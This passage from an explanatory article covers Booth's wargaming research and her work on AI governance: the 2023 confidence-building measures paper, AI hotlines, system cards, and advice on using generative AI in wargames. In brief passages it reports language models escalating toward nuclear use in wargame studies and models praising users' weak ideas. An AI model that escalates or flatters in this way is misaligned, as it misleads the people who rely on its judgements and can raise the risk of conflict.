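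The two sides disagree less about the most serious attacks. According to Hurel and Mott, supporters of persistent engagement accept that conventional deterrence still works against cyber operations with effects like those of an armed attack, but doubt that it works against the steady stream of smaller intrusions.

Tantalus is better evidence about serious cyberattacks than about everyday intrusions, because its designers wanted cyberattacks in the game to do damage comparable to that of conventional attacks. A sceptic like Harknett could therefore accept that players were deterred from launching cyberattacks and still reject deterrence as a way to prevent everyday intrusions.

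Players can also steal state secrets, which is closer to those intrusions. A theft uses one resource and does only light damage. Booth and Reddie don't report how often threats stopped players from stealing, which would be a better test of the sceptics' argument. Even this test would favour deterrence, because a theft in the game always triggers any threat the victim has made, whereas real spies often expect to go unnoticed.

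## Her work on artificial intelligence

Booth's main public works on AI are a 2021 talk, a 2023 workshop report written with 22 other people, and a 2025 talk. All three offer arguments and advice rather than results from an experiment like Tantalus.

### The 2021 talk on unvetted data

In the abstract of the conference talk *More is not better when Designing Ethical ML/AI*, Booth (2021) warned against drawing conclusions from large, unvetted data sets. She was concerned with methods such as clustering, in which software sorts records into groups that nobody defined in advance. These methods need little human involvement, and a decision maker may act on the results without knowing their limits, which are hard to work out without knowing exactly what is in the data.

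Old data also contain past mistakes. Suppose a bank trains a model on its past lending, and its staff used to turn down people from one neighbourhood. Even if the bank leaves ethnicity out of the data, the model can use postcodes to repeat the refusals. Booth promised that her talk would include examples of this kind, in which "seemingly innocuous data elements" lead to discrimination.

Her remedy was to move test cases earlier in the design process. The bank could begin by writing a test in which two applicants who differ only in their postcode should get the same answer. If it writes the test before choosing its data, the test can still affect which data the bank collects. Once the model is finished, the bank will be tempted to patch it or explain the failure away.

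The title overstates the argument. More data can help if someone knows what they contain, and following Booth's 2025 advice to balance sources across periods, regions and ideologies would often mean collecting more. Her abstract ends with a different concern, that it doesn't matter how "true" results are if nobody trusts them. In a military setting, trusting a system too much may be more dangerous, and the 2023 report describes a serious example.

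### Confidence-building measures for AI

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, often voluntary, that lowers the risk of unintended conflict by making rivals more predictable to each other. For example, a state may invite foreign observers to a military exercise so that nobody mistakes it for preparations to attack. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) proposed such measures for foundation models, which are large AI models that are trained on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks.

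The paper came out of a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Booth is one of the paper's 23 authors. The first two are listed in order of contribution and the rest alphabetically, and an author may have contributed by writing, editing or sharing ideas at the workshop. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper which proposals, if any, were hers.

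Its most detailed historical warning is about Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the US warship Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. According to Shoker and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the plane as military and later as civilian, but the crew kept to the first identification. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly worked out that the plane was civilian, but he did not share his assessment because he thought Aegis was better at identifying planes than he was.

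The workshop participants proposed seven measures:

- crisis hotlines between governments
- sharing reports of incidents
- model, transparency and system cards, which document what an AI system can and can't do
- content provenance and watermarks, which help people trace AI-generated material to its source
- collaborative red teaming, in which several parties test a model for dangerous behaviour
- table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis
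- sharing datasets and safety tests

Table-top exercises are the proposal closest to Booth's work on wargames, though that doesn't show that she suggested them. The authors left out cyber risks, which belong to her other main field, because they thought existing legal and diplomatic work on cyber conflict deserved its own forum. This is a reasonable way to limit a paper, but it excludes one obvious route to a crisis, in which a state uses a foundation model to hack another.

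The paper presents confidence-building measures (CBMs) as a companion to treaties. CBMs need fewer parties and less bargaining than treaties, and they are easy to change or drop. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a government can drop a voluntary measure just when a crisis makes it inconvenient.

The paper also argues that rivals can cooperate on safety while keeping their performance research private. This is only partly true because, as the paper notes, red teaming a foundation model often reveals its capabilities, so a rival who joins the exercise may learn what the model can do.

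### Hotlines, incident sharing and system cards

Governments could use a hotline to tell each other what their red lines are. After an incident, one side could also ask the other whether a commander or a machine was responsible.

But a hotline works only if the other side answers. During the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon in February 2023, China's military refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues cite researchers who thought that the Chinese military saw such openness as a disadvantage, or that its officers were afraid of being blamed for a mistake. Whoever answers must also know what happened, and Shoker and colleagues concede that people can't always tell who or what caused an AI system's strange behaviour.

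Organisations in aviation and healthcare commonly report accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. The participants suggested a similar database for international security incidents caused by foundation models, but they didn't settle what would count as an incident. Possible incidents differ in kind, from a model that can suddenly help design a biochemical weapon to a huge disinformation campaign run with an ordinary model.

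They also left open how to check reports without exposing trade secrets or users' data, and why anyone would take part. Other industries use anonymous reports, confidentiality agreements and trusted third parties, which could help protect the secrets. Incentives are probably the harder problem, because a military that reports a near miss also shows its enemies where it is weak, while airlines all benefit from learning about a faulty part.

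A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, its limitations and the results of red teaming. Readers don't need access to the model, so the developer can publish a card without revealing enough for a competitor to copy its work. For military systems, the authors want cards to cover the risk that operators will rely on the model too much. This would help outsiders understand an accident like the one in 1988.

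Outsiders can't easily check a card. It often describes the base model, while the public can use only a version that the developer has since trained to be safer, so an outsider's tests won't reproduce the card's findings. A state may also exaggerate its model's abilities, perhaps to deter an attack, or understate them to keep an advantage. The authors therefore want joint red teaming to back up the cards.

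The paper borrows heavily from nuclear history, but the comparison is limited because states control nuclear weapons, while most developers of foundation models are private. A direct line between two defence ministries would not include the company whose model malfunctioned, and the authors accept that many confidence-building measures will have to involve the companies.

### Developments since 2023

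The idea of an AI hotline has become more popular since the workshop. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) suggested that pairs of states set up hotlines for AI-related operations. Their report for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites precedents such as the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 and a US–Russian link for cyber activities agreed in 2013.

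They thought that India and Pakistan might particularly need one. AI-generated deepfakes and disinformation spread during the two countries' armed conflict in May 2025, so AI could push nuclear powers towards escalation without being part of any weapon.

Su and colleagues also suggested rules of conduct for military systems that use AI, inspired by a 1972 Soviet–US agreement on incidents at sea. Compliance with such rules would be easier to verify than the claims in a system card, because a navy can observe whether a rival's uncrewed vessel keeps its distance even if it can't inspect the software.

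In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

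The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted either side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. Public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November 2026).

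In 2023, the workshop participants failed to settle what counts as an incident. The channel is evidence that two rivals can agree to a hotline before they answer that question, but not that the hotline will work. It also isn't evidence that the workshop influenced the rivals, because hotlines are an old idea.

### Generative AI in wargames

Booth returned to AI in her talk at the Connections UK conference in September 2025. She describes generative AI as building a model from existing data and then guessing what comes next, so it is "always continuing an existing conversation". Her worry from 2021 also applies to a model of armed conflict, which would learn from real cases that people selected and labelled, theories that express their authors' biases, and large amounts of military paperwork. Booth calls the danger reification, which here means that the model's output makes old assumptions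 look like facts.

Booth's rules for designers using AI depend on how much is at stake and whether a person can review the result. She doesn't conclude that designers should avoid AI.

| Kind of task | Booth's rule | Examples from wargaming |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, common in the training data, and using text or images but not both | Use AI | Routine messages, maps and icons, prototypes |
| Moderate stakes, time-consuming, and possible to review | Use AI | Summaries of the literature, draft scenarios, critiques of final reports |
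| Moderate stakes, but impossible to review | Do not use AI | Playing the adversary |
| High stakes | Use AI only if robust validation is possible and other methods are impractical | None, only three question marks |

The rules are easy to apply to a literature summary, because a designer can check it against the articles. They are less clear for the white cell, the game's umpires. Booth lists AI umpires among the "applications to avoid", but her rule for them allows AI if somebody can review its work.

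Booth gives time pressure as one reason for wanting an AI umpire, but a team without time to judge the moves probably won't have time to check an AI's judgements either. She also warns that a model's unknown biases could affect the results and that the umpiring might drift away from the research question.

### The case against an AI adversary

Booth gives three reasons not to use an AI as the red cell, the team that plays the adversary in a wargame. Organisers have good reason to want an AI in this role, because trained people are scarce, expensive and hard to schedule.

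One argument is that the shortage of trained people is a reason to use people rather than software in wargames. Running wargames forces an organisation to train staff who can think like its opponents, and it will have fewer such staff if software takes over the job.

Her second reason is that a model trained on past material may play an "average" Red. Suppose naval officers test a plan for defending an island, and the AI attacks as most published analyses predict. The officers win and gain confidence in their plan. But a real adversary can read the same analyses and do something else, so the officers have tested their plan only against the attack they were most likely to have prepared for.

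Finally, Booth considers the red cell's play impossible to review. Her slides don't explain why, but the likely reason is that no source exists to check a move against. An expert can judge whether a move is plausible, but not whether this adversary would have made it. Having an expert assess every move during the game would also have little advantage over having the expert play Red.

The case is strongest for games that train officers or test a plan. An experiment often needs a predictable opponent, so the International Crisis War Game gives every team the same scripted adversary. An AI could play that role if researchers fixed its behaviour in advance and checked it. Human red cells can also be predictable, hence the worry about players acting out a caricature of Beijing. Designers could also instruct a model to play many different adversaries, including strange ones, but they would still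 need a way to tell a clever surprise from a silly one.

AI players may escalate more readily than people do, which would be a worse fault than being average. Su and colleagues cite several studies and wargames in which language models showed a potential to contribute to escalation or nuclear use. A Red player with this fault would ruin an experiment about escalation. Newer models may behave differently, so a designer would have to test the model she planned to use.

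### The complexity-scarcity gap

Booth lists ways to reduce bias, such as balancing the data, using software that detects bias, and choosing models whose reasoning people can inspect. She also repeats her 2021 proposal that experts write test plans before a model is complete. But she warns that these measures may not be enough, because of what she calls the complexity-scarcity gap.

Simple strategic models work best for conflicts with few actors, existential stakes and clear thresholds, such as a nuclear standoff between two powers. Statistical methods work best when there are many past cases and the question is about groups rather than individuals. Decision makers often need advice about situations that fit neither description. For example, a cyberattack on one member of a divided alliance involves too many actors for a simple model and has too few precedents for statistical methods.

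An AI system will still produce an answer about such a case, but nobody has the data to check it. Su and colleagues describe a similar problem with nuclear crises, which are too rare to provide much data for training AI.

Booth proposes wargames as a partial solution, both to supply data and to check models and their outputs. For example, researchers who want to predict when a threat will stop a cyberattack could train a model on half the games from an experiment like Tantalus, then test how well it predicts the players' choices in the other half.

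Passing would prove less, because it would show that the model predicts players, and it is uncertain how closely players resemble governments. Designers also build their own assumptions into a game's rules, so a model could pass by learning the same assumptions. Booth's proposal is therefore better for rejecting bad models than for certifying good ones. It gives designers another reason to keep AI out of the red cell, since a game in which AI plays one side is poor evidence about how people behave.

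### Which warnings depend on the models of 2025

The last slide of the talk ranks six tasks by the caution they require: summarise, suggest, critique, plan, create and decide. According to Connections UK, the same slide ends the presentation by Tom Mouat, the other speaker in the AI session, so Booth may not have written it alone.

Five of its warnings concern how well models perform. Models can hallucinate plausible falsehoods, and they are bad at making complete lists. They praise users' weak ideas. They can divide a project into tasks, but can't identify what the plan lacks or how the user's situation differs from the typical one. They can write a first draft, but a person has to supply the originality. These claims describe the models of September 2025. Better models could make any of them obsolete, and the one about originality may already be out of date.

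A case from 2026 supports the advice to check sources. US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report prepared with the help of AI wrongly indicated that it carried components related to nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

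The case shows that a mistake made with AI could still reach military planning in 2026. It can't show how often models make such errors, and this one may have been partly the analyst's fault. Shoker and colleagues warned in 2023 that hallucinations can be difficult to detect under military pressure. The case is also a good test for the new US–China channel, because it is unclear whether an analyst's misuse of a chatbot would count as an incident that Washington should report to Beijing.

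Other parts of Booth's advice don't depend on the quality of the models. Designers learn by writing up their own games, and they would miss that learning even if an AI wrote a perfect report. There are also too few historical cases of rare conflicts to check even a better model's answers about them.

Booth believes nobody should give AI a decision that requires legal or moral accountability, because AI "cannot take responsibility for its actions". A court could not put a model on trial, even if the model were more accurate than any general.

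One objection is that AI's inability to take responsibility doesn't by itself rule out every delegated decision, because someone else can take the responsibility. A commander who lets software choose a target could remain accountable for the result, just as she is for the orders she gives her staff.

But this arrangement is fair only if the commander understands what the system is doing and has a real chance to overrule it. The officers in the Iran Air case had the authority to question Aegis and didn't use it. Su and colleagues find broad agreement that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but no agreement on which steps leading up to those decisions people must also control. For example, a president could make the final decision without ever learning which warnings an AI system had filtered out.
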